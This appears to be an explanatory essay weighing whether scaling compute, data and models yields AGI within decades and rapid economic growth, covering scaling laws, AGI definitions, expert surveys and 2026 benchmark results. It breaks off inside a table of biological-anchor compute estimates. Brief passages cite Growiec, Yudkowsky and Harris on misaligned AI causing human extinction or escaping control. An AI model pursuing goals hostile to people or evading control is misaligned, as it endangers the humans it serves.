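# Whether scaling up AI leads to AGI within decades, and what that would mean for near-term economic growth

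## The argument from scaling to early AGI and fast growth

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. The Scaling Up Hypothesis is the claim that developers can build AGI by using more computing power, more data and bigger models, without inventing a new kind of method. Some people who accept the hypothesis conclude that AGI will arrive within a few decades and that the world economy will then grow many times faster than it does now.

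Set out in full, the argument has five premises and two conclusions:

1. Scaling existing methods is enough to produce AGI.
2. The compute requirement, meaning the amount of computation at which scaling would produce AGI, is within human reach.
3. Computing power, data and spending keep growing until developers meet that requirement.

*So AGI arrives within decades.*

4. AGI can replace most human labour.
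5. Companies and governments put AGI to work quickly, and no bottleneck binds. (A bottleneck is a task or input that output depends on and that AI does not make cheap or plentiful.)

*So economic growth rises sharply and soon.*

Premise 1, the Scaling Up Hypothesis, does not by itself imply either conclusion, because it is a claim about what would be enough for AGI, not about when AGI will arrive. The hypothesis could be true and AGI could still never arrive, if it needs a trillion times more computation than humanity can ever pay for. Or AGI could arrive in ten years but hospitals, courts and factories could take another forty to adopt it, in which case growth over the next two decades would look much as it does today. "Soon" is also a stricter requirement than "within decades", since AGI in 2060 would meet the second but do nothing for growth in the 2030s.

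People often skip these steps. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes technology experts who look at the exponential growth of AI and its scaling laws (measured regularities in how a model's errors shrink as its inputs grow) and wonder why the world is not more alarmed. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the further step from AGI to superintelligence, is more careful. It separates whether scaling is enough from whether anyone can sustain it for long enough, and suggests that the second question may be the central one.

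Each of the five premises also adds a chance that the argument fails. For example, someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, granting the ones before it, should give 51% to AGI within decades by this route (0.8³) and 33% to the growth conclusion (0.8⁵). The conclusions could still be true if a premise is false, since researchers might find the missing method next year even if scaling proves insufficient.

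### Training, parameters and compute

Almost every system in this debate is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the network examples, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error, and repeats. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, and the task is to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

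Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) explains that data, parameters and compute have to grow together, because a network needs more parameters to learn from more data, and more parameters require more computation. From 1950 to 2010, the compute used to train AI models doubled about every two years. Since 2010 it has doubled about every six months, which multiplies it by about a thousand in five years. OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model released in 2019, on an estimated 4 billion tokens, and GPT-4, released in 2023, on almost 13 trillion. The largest training run on record at the start of 2025 used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take a single high-end graphics card about 45,000 years.

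Our World in Data attributes much of the recent improvement in AI to scale, and less of it to scientific breakthroughs. This history only partly supports premise 1, because the improvement also depended on a new method. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, and developers then scaled it up with great success.

### Rival definitions of AGI

How soon AGI arrives depends a good deal on how one defines it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted under the researchers' direction, lists eight definitions. OpenAI's charter requires the ability to do most economically valuable work. Surveys of AI researchers have used "high-level machine intelligence", which one version defines as machines that can carry out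 most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Some forecasters use a stricter definition, a system that matches the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues instead scored models on ten cognitive domains taken from psychology. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps.

Transformative AI means AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters often take this to mean a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, in which case a forecast of transformative AI already includes fast growth. Anyone who quotes such a forecast as a date for AGI confuses the two terms and assumes that AGI would replace labour and be deployed quickly.

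The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Definitions of AGI based on cognitive work also leave out physical work. A system could outperform every lawyer and programmer and still be unable to lay bricks or change a dressing, which is one reason the claim that AGI can replace most labour must be a separate premise. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages, in which a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, then enters widely used products, and then affects productivity and employment. Because these stages can happen years apart, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour before 2045 can both be right.

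### Growth rates and doubling times

In this argument, growth means growth in gross world product, the total yearly output of the world economy. Small differences in the growth rate compound into large differences in output. An economy growing at a rate *g* each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, which is 35 years at 2% growth and 2.6 years at 30%. After ten years, the economy is 22% larger at 2% growth and almost fourteen times as large at 30%.

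Estimates of the normal growth rate vary a little. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) puts the historical trend at 2.07% a year. Growiec (2024), in *Existential Risk from Transformative AI*, cites a doubling of world output every 20 to 30 years, or 2.3% to 3.5% a year. Economists who write about AI use "explosive growth" for anything above 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate, so a rise from 3% to 5% would fall far short even though it would be large by ordinary standards.

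Some advocates expect even faster growth. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* made the case for early AGI, argues that growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of this decade. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes him as calling several doublings a year quite possible; two doublings in a year would mean 300% growth.

### How the idea took shape

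The expectation that AI would bring fast growth is older than the argument from scaling. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* describes the inventor Ray Kurzweil as probably the first public intellectual of his generation to argue that AI would radically increase economic activity. It also calls him a key influence on Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who now run OpenAI and Anthropic.

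In *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* (2015), an essay for the website Edge, Sam Harris, a writer trained in neuroscience, calls it increasingly likely that humans will one day build machines with superhuman intelligence. He adds: "We need only continue to produce better computers". He reasons that the brain is ordinary matter and has general intelligence, by which he means the ability to learn new concepts and use them in unfamiliar contexts. He sees no reason why a sufficiently advanced digital computer could not have it too.

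Harris gives no date for AGI beyond "one day", and his only condition is that humanity does not destroy itself or otherwise perish first. He gives no growth rate either, and writes mostly about who would get the output, with little about how fast it would rise. An obedient AGI would free people from drudgery and most intellectual work, he writes, but no law of economics guarantees that they would find other jobs. He thinks the cost of making new devices would fall towards the cost of their raw materials. Under present political arrangements, he expects a few people to become unimaginably rich while the rest are left to starve. He comes closest to describing a mechanism for rapid growth when he imagines a machine no cleverer than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT but a million times faster, which would do 20,000 years of their intellectual work in a week. He uses this example to ask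 whether anyone could control such a machine.

Harris's remark about better computers also differs from premise 1, because it relies on hardware continuing to improve and is compatible with AGI needing algorithms that nobody had thought of in 2015. The existence proof shows that some arrangement of matter can be intelligent, but not that the neural networks of 2015 or today would become intelligent if developers made them larger. He wrote several years before the best-known measurements of scaling laws for language models in 2020, and his essay doesn't discuss training data or model size. Anyone who cites it for early AGI and fast growth would need separate support for both the date and the growth.

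In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the training of systems by reward), argues that the same pattern recurred over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first, but progress levels off and a more general method eventually overtakes it by using far more computation. In chess, deep search beat the champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. The pattern repeated in Go about 20 years later, with the help of programs that learned by playing themselves. In speech recognition, statistical models outperformed systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton attributes this pattern to the falling cost of computation.

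Sutton's essay compares research strategies and argues that search and learning keep benefiting as computation grows. He does not argue that more computation alone would make any existing system generally intelligent, and he gives no date for AGI. He advises building in only the general methods by which a machine can make its own discoveries, which could include methods that do not yet exist. *From AGI to ASI* draws a stronger argument from his essay, that if search is central to intelligence, more compute allows more search and therefore more intelligence. People disagree about whether search is central to intelligence.

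The best-known statement of the hypothesis is *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen. It responded to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. Branwen's main evidence was that GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although it had been trained only to predict the next piece of text. From this and similar results, Branwen argued for the strong scaling hypothesis: once researchers have a network design that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and ever more sophisticated behaviour will emerge. Branwen contrasted this version, the one that amounts to premise 1, with a weak version he attributed to the laboratory DeepMind. In the weak version, scale matters a great deal, but researchers must still discover the right algorithms for each part of the mind, which Branwen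 guessed would take DeepMind another decade or two.

Branwen credited the idea to a few pioneers of connectionism, the early research on neural networks. No one clearly originated the exact phrase "Scaling Up Hypothesis", so readers have to identify the hypothesis by what it claims.

*The Scaling Hypothesis* also considers reasons scaling might fail. Training might need more text than exists, the network design might be incapable of learning abstraction at any size, or models might have to grow by 100 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Branwen thought that GPT-3 had largely answered these worries. But if the last one were true, scaling would work in principle and never deliver anything in practice, so the compute requirement needs its own evidence. Branwen uses hardware trends to address when AGI might arrive. Decades earlier, the roboticist Hans Moravec had projected the falling price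 of computation and predicted that the first systems somewhat below human level would appear in the 2020s. Branwen's expectations for the decade then depend on how much money goes into scaling and how fast compute grows. Even a committed advocate therefore needed premises 2 and 3 to say anything about timing.

Levin and Maas (2020) illustrated the same gap in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*. They wrote that if scaling suffices, adding orders of magnitude more parameters, data and compute would produce AGI, "whether this would come at the level of GPT-5 or GPT-12". GPT-5 has since come out and scored a little over halfway to AGI on the measure by Hendrycks and colleagues. The rest of the range remains possible, and model names are a poor measure of compute.

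Levin and Maas thought it more likely that AGI still required basic discoveries. Part of their evidence was that no AI laboratory had secured even multibillion-dollar yearly funding, although several technology companies could have provided it if shown a convincing route to AGI. Funding is no longer that low. Sarma and colleagues put the yearly investment of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta in AI infrastructure at more than $300 billion. They also caution that a company may spend out of fear that a rival will reach AGI first, so large budgets are good evidence that the inputs are growing but much weaker evidence that scaling is enough to reach AGI.

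Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, written by Tom Davidson in 2021, examined growth as part of the foundation's effort to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) finds that a broad range of economic models predict explosive growth if AI allows capital to substitute for labour, but that researchers disagree about whether such growth is plausible in the next few decades.

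Growiec, an economist in Warsaw, makes nearly the whole argument in a single paper. He starts from the doubling of training compute every six months and expects transformative AI in one to four decades. He argues that human cognitive work has been the scarce input that set the pace of growth. The world's capacity to store, process and transmit data doubles every two to three years, about ten times as fast as world output. Full automation would remove the human bottleneck, and growth could then speed up by as much as tenfold. Growiec defines transformative AI as superhuman at every task essential to the economy, so the replacement of labour follows from the definition. Whether and when scaling will produce such a system remains open.

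Growiec also expects the acceleration only if developers solve the alignment problem by making the AI's goals compatible with long-run human flourishing. If they fail, he expects extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, mainly expects failure. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes his remark that growth stays at 5% a year until AI abruptly kills everyone. The group that Sarma and colleagues call economic skeptics holds a milder view of AGI without an immediate boom. Its members can accept an early date for AGI and still expect the economic transformation in the 2040s or later, because of regulation, the slow reorganisation of firms, and a shortage of robots and factories.

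## Whether scaling alone could produce AGI

Premise 1 combines a measured trend in prediction error with a belief about what that trend will bring. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, separate these into a weak claim and a strong claim. The weak claim is that a model's error on examples it has not seen falls as a power law of training compute. The strong claim is that new cognitive abilities appear as the error falls. Researchers can easily test the weak claim, because it is false if the error stops falling as compute grows, but it matters little unless the error is connected with what models can do. The strong claim matters more, but they argue that nothing could falsify it in its present form, because its supporters don't specify which abilities will appear or when.

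Even the strong claim is weaker than premise 1, since new abilities could keep appearing without ever adding up to nearly all cognitive work. Branwen's wording in *The Scaling Hypothesis* comes closer. He expects sophisticated behaviour to emerge because it is "the easiest way to optimize for all the tasks & data". On this view, any ability that helps a network predict its data should turn up once the network and the data are large enough. (The "weak" version that Branwen attributed to DeepMind is unrelated to the weak claim discussed here.)

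### The scaling laws

Researchers call a model's prediction error its loss. A language model's loss is high when it gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), working mostly at OpenAI, fitted a formula for it in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and C₀ is a constant estimated from experiments. Using ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. Those twenty doublings would take ten years at the pace since 2010 of one doubling every six months.

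Branwen used a nearly identical formula for GPT-3, with an exponent of 0.048. It gives a loss of about 1.73 for GPT-3 and predicts about 1.24 for a model with a thousand times the compute. The exponent varies by domain, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite a range of 0.07 to 0.35 across vision, language and audio. At 0.35, halving the loss would take only about seven times the input.

Two years after Kaplan, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind revised the picture in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They wrote the loss as a sum of three terms:

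L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" models a language model's loss as L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no amount of scaling removes, because some of what people write is unpredictable. The second term is the loss from having too small a model, and the third is the loss from having too little data. The paper estimated E at 1.69, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

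Training compute (C) is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget can add parameters only by using less data. With the best balance between the two, the part of the loss above the floor falls as C to the power −αβ/(α + β), which is about −0.15. Ten times the compute then cuts that part of the loss by 30%, and about 90 times the compute halves it. Most of the difference between 90 and a million comes from subtracting the floor before measuring the improvement.

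The two groups also disagreed about how to divide additional compute between parameters and data. Kaplan's results implied that a developer with ten times the compute should use about five times the parameters and twice the data, while Hoffmann's implied a little over three times as much of each. Hoffmann's group tested their result by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on far less data with about the same compute.

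Later researchers corrected both papers. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the disagreement to Kaplan's use of small models and omission of some parameters from the count. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, recovered Hoffmann's data from a chart and found that the published formula fitted it poorly. Their own fit has a floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.35 and 0.37. This modest change in the exponents means that halving the loss above the floor takes about 50 times the compute instead of 90.

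The weak claim has held up well so far. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. But scaling laws are fitted to past experiments. *From AGI to ASI* describes them as highly predictive over a limited range and notes some known cases where simple ones break down. How far today's models are from AGI is unknown.

### From lower loss to new abilities

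A loss is an average over all the text in a test set, so the same improvement can come from better spelling or from better reasoning. *The Scaling Hypothesis* illustrates this with a network that learns to predict English one letter at a time. A random guesser needs 8 bits per character. Learning how often each letter occurs reduces this to about 5 bits, and learning which words exist reduces it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, sentences start to make sense, but the network still lacks most of what we would call intelligence, even though most of the improvement in loss has already happened. For example, always matching pronouns to names correctly, instead of picking "he" or "she" at random, lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character.

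Branwen argues that the last fraction of a bit of prediction error is the most valuable to remove. To remove it, a model has to know that ice cream freezes in a freezer, remember which characters are dead, and follow a dozen people scheming against each other at dinner. He puts human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and asks how anyone could deny that a model matching it understands everything.

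This gives the strong claim a nearly testable threshold, but the threshold has problems. Shlegeris and colleagues (2022), in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, had people play the same guessing game as the models and found that even fairly small models beat them. Yet people still write better novels than those models. So either the human figure is much lower than people's scores in the game suggest, or predicting text as well as a human does not require a human's abilities. In either case, we can't tell from a loss curve when AGI will arrive. Branwen himself asked what abilities a further 30% cut in GPT-3's loss would bring, and said he did not know and knew of nobody who did.

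Researchers have looked for evidence in how models perform on specific tasks. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Its examples include logical argument, figures of speech and questions about sports, on which Google's LaMDA models scored close to chance below a certain size and much better above it.

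Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sharpness often comes from the choice of metric. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and the model gets each digit right independently with the same probability. As that probability rises from 70% to 90% to 99%, the chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 3% to 35% to 90%. A test that gives credit only for a perfect answer shows a sudden leap, while the average number of wrong digits falls smoothly from 3 to 1 to 0.1. They found this pattern in GPT models doing arithmetic. They also deliberately produced apparently emergent abilities in vision models by choosing a harsh metric.

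I think both sides are partly right, and neither result settles premise 1. A bank that uses a model for arithmetic needs the whole answer to be correct, so the jump is real for the bank even if the underlying improvement is smooth. But if it is smooth, researchers could in principle track it to forecast abilities, which would make the strong claim more testable than Rushing and Gomez-Lavin believe. They make a similar recommendation, that researchers use a range of metrics and register their predictions in advance.

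They also worry that a high score on an IQ test may tell us little about what else a model can do, and better metrics would not remove this worry. A human who scores well on one kind of reasoning test usually scores well on others, which gives psychologists some reason to think the tests measure a common ability. Nobody has established that this is true of language models.

### Why scale might be enough

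Those who think scaling alone could produce AGI have a theory of why prediction should lead to general ability. A network cannot memorise all its training data, so it has to compress the data, and the best compression of a text is often a model of whatever produced it. For example, learning addition takes less capacity than memorising thousands of sums. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made this argument in 2023, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call it the compression hypothesis.

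Some experimental evidence supports this. Li and colleagues trained a small transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The network had no access to the rules or the board, but the researchers could reconstruct the position of the pieces from its internal activity, and the network used that information to choose moves. Other experiments have found similar structures, although these are toy networks, and a board game is far simpler to represent than an economy.

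The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel laid out the wider case in *Will scaling work?* (2023), a debate between two invented characters, a believer and a skeptic. The believer points out that language models get better at reasoning in ordinary language when they train on computer code, which suggests that they learn a general skill common to both. He also points out that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. If evolution went from monkey to human largely by enlarging a design that already worked, engineers might be able to do the same.

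The skeptic answers that having a compressed body of knowledge is different from being able to produce one. Einstein's cleverness lay in coming up with relativity, and a student doesn't match it by learning the theory. In a neural network, the training algorithm does the compressing, so the finished model might hold a lot of knowledge and still be poor at discovering anything. This worry was reasonable in 2023, but the mathematical results of 2026 described below make it harder to maintain.

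The believer's best evidence is the track record. He says benchmark performance had improved consistently over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and asks why a hard limit should lie just between mediocre and advanced reasoning. This is decent evidence that the next increase in compute will bring some improvement, but weaker evidence about whether scaling will reach AGI, because a trend can continue for a long time and still level off before then.

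### Objections and replies

**Learning after deployment.** A language model's parameters normally stop changing when its training ends. A new employee spends months learning how a firm works, but a model begins each task with the same parameters and whatever text its users supply. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that the researchers who ran a 2025 survey listed continual learning, structured memory of past events, long-term planning and causal reasoning among the main shortcomings of current systems. Proponents reply that models already learn within a task from the text in front of them, an ability that improved with scale in GPT-3 without anyone designing it. Longer inputs and written notes extend this ability. Whether notes can replace months of experience is an open question, and a model that needs a person to organise its notes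 has not fully solved the problem.

**Reliability.** In *Beyond big models*, Brodsky quotes Francesca Rossi, an IBM researcher and former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who says models can solve Olympiad mathematics problems and still fail at arithmetic a schoolchild could do. She favours combining neural networks with explicit rules that check their answers, an approach IBM is developing. Errors matter most in long tasks. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time and never catches its mistakes completes a hundred-step task only 37% of the time.

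The same arithmetic also supports the proponents' case. If scale raises the success rate per step to 99.9%, the system completes 90% of those tasks, so a small gain in accuracy can make long jobs feasible. Models can also check their own work, and Patel's believer thinks they can spot a mistake more easily than they can avoid one. Models can use a calculator too, but then part of their ability comes from something other than a larger network.

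**Sample efficiency.** Humans learn from much less data than models do. Patel's skeptic estimates that GPT-4 was trained on text that a person would need 20,000 years to read, and says it still reasoned poorly. He notes that a child who hears that the Sun is at the centre of the solar system immediately sees the night sky differently, while a model has to be trained on the same idea many times in many contexts. Models of that period could learn that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer and then fail to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

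Believers in scaling reply that much of the training text is online shopping pages and other junk that teaches little about reasoning, and that a child does not start from nothing, because hundreds of millions of years of evolution shaped the brain. These replies explain why models learn inefficiently, but they don't show that the inefficiency is harmless. It might only make training more expensive where data are plentiful, but an AGI would also have to learn from few examples where data are scarce, as in a new branch of science or the affairs of a single firm.

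**Text and the physical world.** Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the news agency AFP in early 2025 that making large language models bigger would not be enough to reach human-level AI, as Fortune (2025) reported. He has long argued that a system needs an internal model of how the physical world behaves, which text alone does not provide. A robotics chapter in a report by AAAI (2025) similarly argues that text leaves out much of common sense because people rarely write down what everyone already knows. The chapter adds that a system that can act can test which events cause others, rather than only observing which events go together.

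Proponents can point to the Othello network, which developed an internal representation of a board it was never shown. They can also train models on video and in simulated worlds, which LeCun's remark about language models does not rule out. If AGI means the ability to do cognitive work, a system may not need to know what it is like to carry a tray of glasses. The AAAI chapter is itself fairly optimistic. It finds no intrinsic obstacle to building robots with human-level performance and suggests that researchers may already have some or even most of the building blocks.

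Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of deep learning, argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that scaling laws are observations that might not hold forever, unlike the law of gravity. He added that they describe how well models predict words, which is different from comprehension. He wanted AI to combine neural networks with symbol manipulation, the rule-based processing that dominated early AI research.

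The believer in Patel's debate answers that engineers built working steam engines about a century before anyone had a full theory of thermodynamics. He also says that GPT-4 overcame the failures critics had predicted. I find this persuasive against the claim that neural networks had hit a wall in 2022, which the next four years disproved. It has less force against Marcus's point about symbols, because many current systems write and run computer programs. Whether this vindicates Marcus depends on whether one credits the program or the network that wrote it.

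**Fixed structure.** In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, a self-published monograph, Kriuk (2026) says that scaling has let AI systems handle many tasks but has done almost nothing to help them change their own structure. A transformer remains a transformer even when a decision tree would suit the problem better. This seems a weak objection to premise 1, because AGI is about what a system can do, and a transformer can write and run the code for a decision tree. Kriuk's better point is that developers still choose the data, design the rewards and set up the evaluations. He says this work has grown along with the models. If so, AI progress has never come from scaling alone.

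### What AI researchers think

The best-known evidence of expert doubt is a survey that AAAI published in March 2025. In it, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

Journalists reported the question in different ways. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* narrowed it to scaling large language models, and TechSpot described it as adding computing power and data to current models. The actual question covered every current approach, so the respondents' doubt was broader than the Live Science version suggests. But it asked only about scaling those approaches up, so a respondent who expected AGI from a moderately improved version of today's systems could also have answered "unlikely".

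The sample also has limits. Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents also chose which topics to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robotics, and the robotics chapter includes a warning about self-selection. The 76% may therefore not be 76% of all 475 respondents, although several news reports presented it that way.

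Among those who answered the reasoning questions, 62% thought that at least half of a system's techniques would have to be symbolic for it to reason at a human level. This suggests that many respondents doubted neural networks themselves as well as the returns to making them larger. We can check this view against progress in mathematics, where one would expect symbolic methods to matter most and where systems built mainly on neural networks have since made great progress.

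The survey is reasonable evidence of what academic AI researchers believed in early 2025. Academics have little access to the largest models and may underrate them, while people at AI companies know more but gain from optimism. As Fortune notes, predictions of early AGI help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars in spending. I would give the 76% some weight as a reason not to be confident in premise 1, but less weight than the results since then.

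### The results of 2026

The three tests below are harder than those debated in 2023, when Patel's skeptic complained that popular benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, mostly tested facts one could find with a web search. The newer tests are meant to make memorising answers much less useful.

ARC-AGI-3 puts a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. Humans can solve all of the environments. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best of the leading models scored 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026. In September the foundation tested OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes observations to a model, carries out its actions and manages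 what it remembers. Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other companies' models.

Even the lower score counts against the view that such systems can only repeat patterns from their training data. Different software raised the model's score by 37 points, with no change in its parameters or training compute. The scores fit a proponent's claim that Astra already had the ability and the standard harness concealed it. They also fit a sceptic's claim that engineers had to compensate for a weakness in memory, which is close to the objection about learning after deployment.

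FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5% at the launch in July 2025 and that Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch corrected and shortened the set in between, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but no plausible correction explains an increase that large.

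AI has done mathematical research that goes beyond such tests. *From AGI to ASI* lists a proof about the equations of fluid flow, a batch of hundreds of manuscripts, and some results that are still only candidates. Many of the manuscripts are in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. A new proof that passes this check cannot have been copied from the training data, so such proofs are some of the best evidence against the view that models only recall what they were trained on.

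*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) introduced a test of 2,500 difficult questions written by specialists in many subjects. The paper warns that even a high score would not by itself suggest AGI, because the questions have definite answers that are easy to check. The same caution applies to FrontierMath and, to a lesser extent, to ARC-AGI-3. Developers can train a system by trial and error when a computer can immediately check whether it succeeded. This is much harder for tasks like running a school or negotiating a merger, where the results may take years to appear and people may disagree about whether they were good.

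So the sceptics of 2022 and 2023 underestimated how far these methods would go in mathematics and unfamiliar puzzles. The results don't show whether the same methods extend to nearly all cognitive work, or how much of the improvement came from scale.

### Strict and loose readings of "alone"

More than scale changed between GPT-3 and GPT-6 Astra. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes three successive breakthroughs. The first was GPT-3, which showed the value of scaling. The other two are not scaling in the ordinary sense. The second was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers, and it made chatbots such as ChatGPT possible. The third was reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement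 learning on problems with checkable answers, and the models use more computation when answering (inference compute).

"Scaling alone" can be read strictly, as increasing only the compute, data and parameters used in a fixed recipe, such as a transformer that learns to predict text. It can also be read loosely, to include better training methods, reinforcement learning, more inference compute and useful software around the model, as long as AGI doesn't require a new kind of method.

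OpenAI has run something close to a test of the strict reading. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was its largest attempt until then to improve a model mainly through more text prediction. In *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI reported that the model solved 37% of the problems in a mathematics competition, up from 9% for the older GPT-4o. Scale helped a great deal, but training for reasoning helped much more, since o3-mini, a smaller model trained that way, solved 87%.

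GPT-5 came out six months after GPT-4.5 and was a better model overall. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train it because additional reinforcement learning on a smaller model gave better returns at the time. Epoch expected the drop to be temporary and GPT-6 to probably use more. If the estimate is right, the leading company's main model improved for a generation while its total training compute fell, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the size of the training run explains all progress.

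A good argument for scale is that earlier scaling may have been necessary for the later methods to work at all. Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. Patel's believer describes a model that gets a long proof right once in a hundred attempts, learns from that success, and improves to ten successes in a hundred and then ninety. A small model like GPT-2 would never have succeeded, so it would have learned nothing. The later methods also improve with more compute, so developers who adopted them continued to scale, but applied the compute to these methods.

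A bolder reply is that better algorithms only reduce the compute needed to get the same result. *The Scaling Hypothesis* suggests that even the transformer mostly improved efficiency, and that older recurrent networks would probably have worked too, with much more compute. *From AGI to ASI* attributes most measured efficiency gains to many small changes, which fits this view. If all improvements are like this, the strict reading could be true in principle. But reinforcement learning seems to do more than save compute. It gives the model feedback on which of its own attempts succeed, information that a fixed collection of human text barely contains. No one knows whether pure text prediction would reach the same abilities with a billion times the compute, and such a test is unlikely to be funded.

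Advocates of scaling have mostly held the loose reading. In 2020 Branwen imagined training a far larger transformer on video and robotics data as well as text, and using it as the core of a system that would learn by reinforcement on thousands of tasks. In a note added in 2025, he judged that this had roughly come true. Patel put 70% on reaching AGI by 2040 through scaling together with algorithmic progress and better hardware, and 30% on the skeptic being right about language models and anything roughly like them. His 70% is often a useful summary of informed optimism in 2023, but it does not measure belief in the strict reading.

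The loose reading becomes empty if every future invention counts as an improvement to existing methods, so its supporters should say beforehand what would count as a new kind of method. A reasonable test case is a system that keeps updating its own parameters safely while it works. If AGI turned out to need this ability, and no extension of current training could provide it, the loose reading would be false.

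With that limit in place, I think the loose reading is plausible and better supported than when AAAI ran its survey, although it could still prove wrong if AI can't learn continually or do work without quick feedback. The strict reading has much less support, since the largest recent gains came after developers changed their methods. The loose reading also makes it harder to estimate how much compute AGI will take, because that amount depends on the algorithms used.

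## Why the hypothesis does not by itself give a date

The claim that enough compute produces AGI is compatible with any arrival date. Suppose AGI requires *R* operations of training compute, the largest training run today uses *C*, and developers multiply *C* by *g* every year. Then:

years until AGI = log(*R* / *C*) / log(*g*)

The formula gives no date without a value for *R*, and some value of *R* will produce any future year. The growth factor is a product of several trends, which Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* lists as growth in spending on the largest training runs, growth in the computation a dollar buys, and progress in algorithms. A date therefore requires at least four numbers, of which the requirement, *R*, is the least certain.

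### Estimates from biology

Nobody has trained an AGI, so researchers have to estimate indirectly how much computation training one would take. The best-known attempt is Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), where TAI stands for transformative AI. It gives six estimates of how much computation nature used to produce human intelligence, which differ in what they count. All six assume that developers use the algorithms of 2020.

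| Anchor | Basis | Median training FLOP | Her weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, about 32 seconds per training example | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like computation, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, about 9 hours per example | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
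| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, about a year per example | 10³⁸ | 15% |
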